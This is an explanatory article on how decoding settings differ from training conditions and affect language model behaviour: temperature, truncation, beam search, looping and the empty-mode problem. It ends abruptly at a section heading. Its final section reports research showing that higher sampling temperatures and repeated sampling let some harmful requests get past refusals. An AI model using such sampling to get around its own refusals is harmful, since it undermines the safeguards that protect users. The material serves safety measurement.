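# Train-inference mismatch in language model decoding and its effects on behaviour

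## How training and text generation differ

Train-inference mismatch is a difference between the conditions under which developers train a language model and those under which it later generates text ("inference" means running a finished model). A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and most of its training consists of fitting those probabilities to existing text. Neural language models "are not inherently generative", as *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) observes. Producing new text takes a further procedure, called decoding, which turns the probabilities into words. The people who run the model choose this procedure, sometimes long after training has finished. They can make the output more predictable or more varied, forbid certain words, enforce a format, insert sentences of their own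 or cut a response off at a fixed length.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), it usually has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries. One extra entry marks the end of the text.

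The text already present when the next token is due is the prefix. For any prefix, the network computes one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers, called scores or logits, can take any value, so a formula known as the softmax converts them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the score of token v, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution, which assigns every possible next token a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. Because an exponential is never zero, even a token that would make no sense at that point gets some probability. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a passage gives the model's probability for the passage.

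A language model's network outputs a probability distribution over all possible next tokens, and a separate step outside the network picks one of them. Aboulalaâ therefore warns against the common description of a language model as something that predicts the next best word.

### What each stage of training scores

Training usually has three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

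In pretraining, developers join a very large collection of documents into one long stream of tokens and cut it into blocks of a fixed length, such as 4,096 tokens. At each position in a block, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training program looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the average loss.

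*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the sentence about the quick brown fox as an example. After "The quick brown fox", training raises the probability of "jumps". The next prefix is "The quick brown fox jumps", and the target is "over". The prefix always comes from the document, even if the network had favoured a word other than "jumps". This process samples no tokens, so temperature, truncation and the other decoding settings don't apply.

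Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller and better collection of text, such as model answers to instructions. It too involves no decoding, although another model may have written the text beforehand. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields, then using them to produce training data for the final model. The specialists' decoding settings affect the final model only through the text that resulted, because training computes the loss on that text exactly as it would on a textbook.

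Reinforcement learning trains a model on text that the model itself has just generated. Part of the motivation is that existing text often leaves out what a model would need to learn. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) gives the example of a passage that contains a mathematical problem and its final answer but no derivation. The training program samples a group of responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt and assigns each a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the common group-based method, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. An update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong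 ones.

Reinforcement learning needs a decoding procedure to generate rollouts, so the decoding settings developers choose determine which texts can receive a reward.

### One step of generation

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for some prefix. A decoding procedure can change these probabilities in several ways before it picks a token.

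It starts with temperature, written T, a number by which the program divides every score before applying the softmax:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Applying a temperature T is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is one. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A is the most probable token. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum of 0.46 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots instead, and rescaling gives a flatter distribution of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to A, and the limit is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability of being chosen.

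Truncation removes tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8, A alone is not enough at 0.6, but A and B together reach 0.9, so C is removed and rescaling gives A 0.67 and B 0.33. Top-k with k at 2 would do the same here, but the two rules give different results in real text. Aboulalaâ contrasts the prefix "The capital of France is", after which a fixed k keeps many implausible tokens, with "The story begins with", after which the same k may remove good ones. Top-p adapts to both but still needs tuning. A small p comes close to greedy decoding, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that a large p can bring back degenerate text.

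A mask sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Software that enforces a format does this at every step, with a parser working out which tokens could still lead to valid output. Forbidding A in the example leaves B at 0.75 and C at 0.25. (The effect of repeated masking on whole outputs is harder to see from this arithmetic.)

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
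| No change | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Mask on A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The usual order is temperature, top-k, top-p and then rescaling. Aboulalaâ calls this a convention and notes that the order matters. The position of a mask matters too. If top-p of 0.8 comes before a mask that removes token A, only B remains and is always chosen. If the mask comes first, B has a probability of 0.75. That is below 0.8, so top-p also keeps C, which is then sampled a quarter of the time. Two programs with identical settings can therefore behave differently if they apply these steps in different orders.

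Next, unless decoding is greedy, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. This is equivalent to dividing a line of length one into a segment for each token, as long as that token's probability, then picking a random point on the line and outputting the token whose segment contains it.

The chosen token joins the prefix, the network computes a new distribution, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. One such rule ends generation when the end-of-text token is chosen. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) also lists stopping at a fixed length or when a particular string appears. Temperature, truncation and masks all change the probability of the end-of-text token, as they do for other tokens, so settings that seem to concern only word choice can also make responses longer or shorter. A length limit ends generation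 whether or not the response is finished.

### Which settings match training

Welleck and colleagues point out that sampling tokens one by one at temperature 1, with no truncation and no mask, is mathematically equivalent to drawing a whole text from the model's own distribution. This makes plain sampling the natural baseline for a model that has gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, even though neither stage involves sampling from the model.

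After reinforcement learning, a mismatch is a difference from the sampler used for rollouts, which varies between developers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends using top-p or top-k during reinforcement learning to keep extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. DeepSeek's training program stores the list of tokens that truncation removed at each step and removes the same tokens when it computes the update. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with delayed rollouts, reports experiments at temperature 1 without truncation. For a model trained with top-p of 0.95, plain sampling would be a departure from the training conditions.

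The stopping rule also affects training. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, and about 30% of responses reached that limit. Those responses had no answer to check, so a developer has to decide whether to count them as failures or exclude them from the update.

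Outsiders often cannot tell which sampler a model was trained with. Wang and colleagues surveyed 19 training programs, three inference engines, and 123 technical reports and public recipes. They found that 55 entries disclosed the training sampler. Seven of those 55 sampled from an altered distribution but computed updates as if it were unaltered.

Engineers who work on reinforcement learning use "training-inference mismatch" more narrowly. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), for example, use it in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* for the gap between the distribution that generates rollouts and the distribution that the training program uses to learn from them. The broad sense of train-inference mismatch includes that gap and also any change a company makes to generation after training.

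### Three routes from mismatch to behaviour

Decoding settings affect behaviour most directly by reweighting tokens. Temperature, truncation and masks change the tokens' probabilities but not the network's scores. Anyone with the scores can compute the exact effect on a single step, as in the table. Small shifts compound over a long response. If token A had a probability of 0.6 at each of ten consecutive positions, plain sampling would pick it every time in about 0.6% of responses. At a temperature of 0.5, the figure would be about 8.6%, fourteen times as high.

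A mismatch can also arise from the prefix, even if decoding leaves the probabilities at the current step unchanged. When the model has to continue text that it would rarely have produced, it has seen few similar prefixes in training from which to learn good continuations. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a template that ends in "token" where the natural continuation is "tokenization". Because the template forces an unusual token boundary, the model continues with the fragments "i", "zat" and "ion". A repair called token healing deletes the template's last token and lets the model choose again, requiring the new text to begin with the deleted letters.

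Reweighting often leads to unusual prefixes. Sampling at a high temperature may select an improbable token, or a mask may rule out every better option, and that token then becomes part of the prefix for all later text. This can affect what follows, but Aboulalaâ's claim that one such token derails all later text seems too strong as a general rule. A milder form of the problem, called exposure bias, affects all generation because prefixes come from documents during training but from the model's own text during generation.

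The program that generates text and the program that trained the model can also compute different probabilities from the same parameters and prefix. Developers commonly use one program for fast generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, and another for computing updates, such as FSDP or Megatron. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the disagreement between them to differences in low-level routines, order of addition and numerical precision. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

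The training and generation programs typically assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference per token but a maximum that could reach 1.0, where one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. DeepSeek's report describes how larger differences can arise in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The two programs can select different sub-networks for identical input, and so use different parameters.

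### Harmless and useful mismatches

Some changes to generation don't alter the probabilities of the model's outputs. Speculative sampling, for example, uses a second language model to speed up generation but aims to draw from the same distribution as plain sampling. Engineers occasionally make deliberate use of a numerical mismatch. Li and colleagues cite QeRL, a method that generates rollouts from a reduced-precision copy of the model and uses the resulting noise to explore more varied responses.

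Truncation is the best-known useful mismatch. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, argued that the distributions of language models have a tail of improbable tokens whose probabilities are unreliable. Aboulalaâ puts the tail's total probability at a few percent. If it were 3%, for example, a 500-token response generated by plain sampling would contain about fifteen tokens from the tail, and there would be almost no chance of avoiding them all.

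It is less clear why the tail is unreliable. One hypothesis that Welleck and colleagues report is that models learn to overestimate the probability of unlikely tokens in general, because the training loss is very high when a model gives almost no probability to a token that then occurs. Another is that the output layer's limited capacity is responsible.

In support of truncation, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of the language. This guarantee is modest, since a possible token can still be a poor choice, and a threshold may discard good tokens along with bad ones. It also does not establish which rule to use. Welleck and colleagues cite tests of the older Llama 2 models in which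 no method was best for open-ended writing, while simply adjusting the temperature usually beat the alternatives on code generation and translation.

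## Searching for the most probable text

Truncation narrows the choice of tokens but still leaves the outcome to chance. An older approach removes chance by searching for the one text to which the model assigns the highest probability, which statisticians call the mode of the distribution. The search often ends in an empty response, or in one sentence that repeats until the length limit, even though training raises the probability of good text, which makes the mode seem a natural goal.

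### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but this does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 as the first token and token B a probability of 0.4. After A, many tokens are plausible, and the most probable one has a probability of only 0.3. After B, one token has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a two-token text with a probability of 0.18, although the most probable two-token text starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

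Beam search makes such misses rarer by keeping several partial texts at once, and the number kept is called the beam size. At each step, the program extends every partial text with every token in the vocabulary, computes the probability of each result and keeps only the most probable ones. Texts that already end with the end-of-text token stay on the list unchanged. With a beam size of 2, the program keeps both A and B after the first step of the example and finds the better text at the second. A beam size of 1 is the same as greedy decoding. Even with a wide beam, the program can discard a prefix of the most probable text, which researchers call a search error.

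Both methods depart from training because pretraining and fine-tuning reward accurate next-token probabilities, and nothing in the loss makes the most probable whole text a good one.

### The most probable run of a biased coin

The most probable outcome of a random process can be unlike the typical ones, and so improbable that it almost never occurs. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads account for about 97% of the total probability.

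Greedy decoding applied to the coin gives heads every time because heads is more likely on every toss. The 60% probability of heads is exactly right, so the strange result doesn't show that the model is faulty. Plain sampling from the same probabilities would give an ordinary-looking mix of heads and tails.

### Exact search and the empty translation

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested what happens when a neural machine translation (NMT) decoder always finds the mode. Their main model translated 2,169 English news sentences into German.

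Checking every possible translation is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne instead used the fact that each extra token can only lower a text's probability. Their program searches through prefixes and abandons any that is less probable than the best complete translation found so far, starting with the one from beam search, because no continuation of that prefix could be more probable. This leaves few enough prefixes to search, and the result is certain to be the mode.

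They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation on a scale up to 100.

| Decoding | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation (the mode) was empty, containing only an end-of-text token. Greedy decoding and beam search did well because they failed to find the mode. Even a beam size of 100 missed it for 53.6% of the sentences. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), reports that in a similar test, quality peaked at a beam size of 10, and translations became too short with larger beams. A larger and better model by Stahlberg and Byrne still had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences.

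An empty translation can be more probable than a full one because a full translation's probability is the product of many numbers below one, while an empty translation's is just the probability of starting with the end-of-text token. If each of 30 tokens had a probability of 0.7, the whole translation would have a probability of about 0.00002, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.0001 would be more probable. The effect should be strongest for long sentences, and the most probable translation was indeed empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

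A minimum length helped only a little. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to exceed a quarter of the source sentence's length, many results were only slightly longer than that. Dividing a translation's log probability by its length, a common correction, brought the lengths back to normal. On the 48.3% of the test set where they could run this comparison, exact search with the correction scored 36.4, slightly below ordinary beam search at 37.0. Exact search restricted to the length of the human reference scored 37.9, which suggests that the most probable translation of the right length is a good one.

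### Repetition in open-ended writing

A story or an article can continue in more ways than a sentence can be translated, and the usual failure in continuing one is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI, openings of up to 40 tokens from web pages outside its training data. They generated 5,000 continuations of at most 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

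They also computed each set of texts' perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely options.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam size 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
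| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The lower repetition rate of beam search makes it look better than it is, because wider beams gave shorter texts, which leave less room for loops. From a beam size of 64, the model tended to stop immediately after the opening, much as translation models produce empty translations.

Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. Once the phrase's next token is the most probable one at every step, greedy decoding cannot stop repeating the phrase.

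Beam search is unlikely to have missed texts that were both better and more probable, because human text had a much lower probability per token than the looping text. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this lower probability is a property of language itself, since good writers avoid stating the obvious and regularly use words that a reader could not have guessed. They concluded that bigger models with the same training objective would probably not solve the problem.

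Their remedy was top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling. It came close to human text on both measures in the table. It also scored highest, at 0.97, on a combined measure of human ratings and statistical similarity, although top-k with k at 640 was close behind at 0.94. Methods that set any token probabilities to zero score very low on the combined measure, so they mixed the untruncated distribution back in with a weight of 0.1. The two scores are therefore for samplers slightly different from the ones people use.

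### Text that never ends

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that common decoding procedures can generate endless text to which the model gives zero probability.

A decoding procedure is incomplete if it excludes some tokens at every step, as greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p do. A model is consistent if it gives endless texts a total probability of zero, so that plain sampling eventually stops with probability 1. Networks whose internal values stay within fixed bounds are consistent, because they always give the end-of-text token at least some minimum probability ξ > 0. The chance that a text is still running after t tokens is therefore at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero.

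Welleck and colleagues proved that there is a consistent model from which an incomplete procedure generates endless text with probability one. They constructed a small network that always gives ordinary tokens positive scores and the end-of-text token a negative one, so the end-of-text token ranks last at every step. Plain sampling will eventually pick it, but a procedure that drops even one token from the bottom of the ranking will always drop this one.

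Truncated sampling can prevent a text from ever ending. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and at every step A has a probability of 0.60, B has 0.39 and the end-of-text token has 0.01. Plain sampling stops after 100 tokens on average. Top-k sampling with k = 2 never stops, because it keeps only A and B. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 also keeps only A and B, because their combined probability is 0.99, so it never stops either.

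The proof shows only that such a model can exist, so Welleck and colleagues also tested trained models. They first used two older types of recurrent network and counted continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. Greedy decoding reached this limit for 12.35% of prompts with the simpler network and 1.53% with the stronger one, while plain sampling never reached it. They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, and greedy decoding reached a limit of 500 tokens for 37.91% of prompts. Some of those texts might have ended a little after the limit, so this is weaker evidence of endless text than the recurrent network results.

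They proposed two repairs. A sampler can always keep the end-of-text token among its candidates, which guarantees an ending but doesn't stop the text from going round in circles first. Alternatively, developers can build the network so that the probability of the end-of-text token rises at every step. This brought GPT-2's figure down to zero, at the cost of worse predictions: perplexity on test articles rose from 20.92 to 27.25. Most services simply rely on a length limit. (A mask can also cause loops, by forbidding the tokens that would lead out of them.)

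### Do errors compound?

For years, a popular explanation for repetition was that exposure bias compounds. On this account, one bad token makes the prefix unfamiliar, which leads to more bad tokens and an even less familiar prefix.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, made this precise by borrowing from imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. A program that has seen only good driving may not know how to get back from the edge of the road. Let ε be the model's average error per token when the prefixes come from real text, and let T be the length of the generated text. If R is the total extra error during generation compared with a perfect model, then

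Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower bound applies to a model that makes the same number of errors on its own text as on real text. The upper bound covers the worst case, in which an early error makes every later token wrong. An error at step t then causes up to T − t more, so the upper bound grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of 500 tokens and an ε of 0.001, the bounds are 0.5 and 250. Test loss does not show where a model falls between these bounds, because developers compute it on real prefixes.

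Arora and colleagues measured how error accumulates in the smallest GPT-2, using 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and continuing each text to at most 512 tokens. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. They reported that it exceeded the lower bound by 61% for greedy decoding, 70% for beam search and 39% for plain sampling, although a figure caption in the same work puts greedy decoding above 70%. In place of a perfect model, they used another copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia. That copy was also trained only on real prefixes, so its predictions of how a badly damaged text should continue are doubtful.

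An earlier experiment suggests instead that a model's own prefixes do not do serious harm. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if they did, replacing them with real text should make the next words much better. They trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia articles and had it continue real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and strings of random words. They saw no noticeable difference in quality between its continuations of real text and of its own. Even after shuffled words, the model soon returned to writing fairly good sentences, a behaviour they called self-recovery.

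They also divided the BLEU score of continuations from real prefixes by the score of continuations from the model's own prefixes. If exposure bias were serious, this ratio should be well above 1 and rise as the prefix gets longer. It stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens. Shuffling the real prefixes raised the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.10, so it is sensitive to damaged prefixes. But the ratio does not measure whether a continuation fits its prefix. A second measure that does also showed a gap of only one or two percent.

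The two results conflict less than they seem to. He et al. deliberately used plain sampling, in which a random draw can take the text out of a bad stretch. Greedy decoding has no random draws, and Arora et al. found much more excess error with it. Still, the 39% they report for plain sampling is hard to reconcile with a gap of a percent or two, and the two groups may differ because they measured different things.

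Exposure bias cannot explain the empty translations, because the decoder chooses the empty translation at the first step, before the model has produced any prefix.

### Rare noise and the true mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model would have bad modes. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is another name for searching for the mode.) They propose that the cause is a small amount of monotonous noise in the training data, such as missing translations or responses that merely copy the question.

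Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and with probability ε the data contains one of ten equally likely bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has probability ε/10, so a bad output is the most probable only if ε exceeds one third. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. With ten bad outputs again, a bad one becomes the most probable once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were bad, exact search would always return a bad output, even though sampling would almost never produce one.

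Varied noise has the opposite effect. If every word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake, sampled stories contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no mistakes, because the correct spelling is the most likely option for each word. Temperature and truncation are well suited to removing this kind of noise, which may be why they work so well in practice.

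Yoshida and colleagues then ran exact search on larger models. The mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences in a Chinese-English translation model. For LLaMA-7B, a general model from Meta, it was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The share fell to 16% and 7.7% in two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, whose training examples always included a full answer. When LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. In the translation model, the mode was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though their empty translations had a lower probability. The noise argument predicts this, because the number of good translations grows faster with length than the probability of the empty one falls.

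If noise only hides the good texts, excluding it should reveal them. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, the empty translation had a probability of about 0.04%. The most probable 12-token translation, at about 0.007%, was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Nearly all the outputs they found this way were fluent and relevant, provided the length allowed a full sentence.

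Stahlberg and Byrne's good score at the reference length supports this conclusion for translation, but the case is much weaker for longer writing. Exact search at a fixed length takes so much computation that Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens, and GPT-2's loops take more tokens than that to appear. The coin example is also a problem for the argument, because its most probable run is nothing like a typical one even though every run has 100 tosses and the data contains no noise.

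Yoshida and colleagues tried an approximate method on LLaMA-7B, in which a second model steered beam search away from low-quality responses. Human raters preferred the steered responses 55.0% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5%. But the second model was trained on general quality scores, so it may have improved the responses in ways other than removing degenerate ones. The researchers call this experiment suggestive.

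### Reasoning models that loop

Repetition seemed to fade as models grew and developers trained them on better instruction data. It came back with reasoning models, which write long traces full of restatements, checks and fresh starts. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 words or tokens, appeared at least 20 times.

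Every model looped at low temperatures, and the rate fell as the temperature rose. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, the teacher model that produced its training examples, looped in 4%. Looping was more common on harder problems, where OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of greedy responses, compared with 13% on easier ones.

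A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as rarely as its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. They propose that a model spreads probability over several steps when it cannot distinguish which one would make progress. Suppose the training examples take the right next step with probability 0.7 and go back to restate something with probability 0.3. If the student cannot distinguish the right step from four wrong ones, its training loss is lowest when it gives each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating still has a probability of 0.3, which makes it the most probable option, so greedy decoding chooses it every time.

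They reproduced this in a small network trained on an artificial puzzle, in which one of five paths led to a goal and the training examples sometimes returned to the start. Greedy decoding solved 5.5% of the puzzles, while random guessing would have solved 20%. Adding some wrong turns to the training examples made a higher temperature useful. Sampling at a temperature of 1 then got the network out of loops, but didn't teach it the right path. It solved about 72% of the puzzles, with attempts averaging 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

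Very small errors can also cause loops if they persist. In another version of the puzzle, the training examples tried all five paths equally often. The network came to favour one or two of them slightly, and tended to favour the same ones on every return. Greedy decoding kept going down the same paths and solved 44% of puzzles, while sampling solved about 99%. This loop was preventable in training: when the examples favoured paths not yet tried, greedy decoding solved every puzzle. (Taehyun Kim later alerted Pipis and colleagues to a fault in how they had trained these small networks. They trained the networks again, and the main conclusions held.)

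It is less certain whether the same mechanisms operate in full-sized models. Pipis and colleagues took one looping response from OpenThinker3-1.5B, cut it just before the final loop, and had QwQ-32B continue it greedily. QwQ-32B made substantial progress, so the prefix alone had not made the loop inevitable, but this was a single case. QwQ-32B also has a 4% looping rate of its own, so the comparison between student and teacher explains the difference in their looping rather than all of the looping.

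### Recommended sampling settings

Most developers of reasoning models now advise users to keep the temperature high enough to avoid loops. Pipis and colleagues cite the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In their own measurements, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer responses than their teacher, which would cost more for users who pay by the token.

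The advice also matters for research, because testers often set the temperature to zero so that others can repeat their results. With a reasoning model, they may then record loops that users with the recommended settings would seldom see. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which compares how much effort people and models spend on the same problems, cites this risk. The models' effort matched human effort more closely when the researchers sampled at a nonzero temperature and combined several runs. Combining runs also averages out random variation, so the temperature may explain only part of the improvement.

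## Refusals at different sampling temperatures

The higher temperatures that keep reasoning models from looping can also weaken refusals. A chat model trained to decline harmful requests may refuse one under greedy decoding but answer it in some samples at a higher temperature. At ordinary temperatures the effect is small on average. It occurs mainly on a minority of requests, so sampling each request many times reveals much more of it than sampling once.

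### Why refusals depend on their opening

Refusals tend to begin in a few fixed ways, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), compared Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training. At each position in a response, they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions P and Q:

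D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" (Qi et al., 2024) compares the next-token distributions of models with and without safety training on harmful responses. It measures the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment. Models without safety training also produced harmful content less often when their responses were made to start with a refusal phrase. Safety training can therefore prevent a lot of harmful output by changing little more than the opening of a response.

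*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this concentration to differences in training loss between the tokens of a refusal. Suppose that before safety training a model gives a refusing first token a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. Once that token is in the prefix, the model may already give the next word of the refusal a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Most of the training signal then comes from the opening. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds two more causes. People who write example refusals usually decline in the first few words, and developers often penalise large departures from the original model during training, which favours changes at only a few positions.

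### An example with two openings

Suppose a response can start with only two tokens. At temperature 1, the token that begins a refusal has probability 0.98 and the token that begins an answer has probability 0.02, so the odds of refusing are 49 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces the odds to their square root, 7 to 1, which lowers the refusal token's probability to 0.875. The chance that at least one of ten responses starts with the answer token then rises from about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) to about 74% (1 − 0.875¹⁰).

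A higher temperature can also produce refusals. If the refusing token had a probability of 0.4, greedy decoding would never refuse, plain sampling would refuse 40% of the time, and a temperature of 2 would raise that to about 45%.

The example leaves out three complications. A response that opens with an offer of help can still decline in its second sentence. Every later token also comes from a flatter distribution, so a response that starts to answer may turn into nonsense. With a real vocabulary, there are also many possible openings, including several that begin a refusal in different words.

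These other openings matter a lot in practice. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to each of 1,019 harmful requests that it had refused under greedy decoding.

| Qwen2.5-7B's response | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
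| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The share of responses with standard refusal openings fell by 25 percentage points, but the share of coherent non-refusals rose by only two. Howard and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Across seven models, it predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy response would be a refusal. The network's state therefore already favours refusing before the response begins, and a sample that misses one refusal opening often begins with another.

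### Measurements on chat models

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He sampled five responses at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, and another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose from 4.9% to 12.6%. (Some labels differ even at temperature 0, because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent labelling.)

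But full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, occurring in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to comply. Sampling may also have turned some answers into refusals, as in the example where the refusing token has a probability of 0.4.

The inconsistency depended heavily on the topic. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses across all temperatures had the same label. By this standard, 89.3% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were.

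*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found a similar pattern in an older model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The decoding settings hardly changed the chance that a single response was undesirable. But as the temperature rose, more requests had a non-negligible chance of an undesirable response, so scoring each request by the worst of many samples gave very high failure rates. In Llama 2 7B Chat, though, the failure rate for single responses rose noticeably with temperature.

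### Measurements on reasoning models

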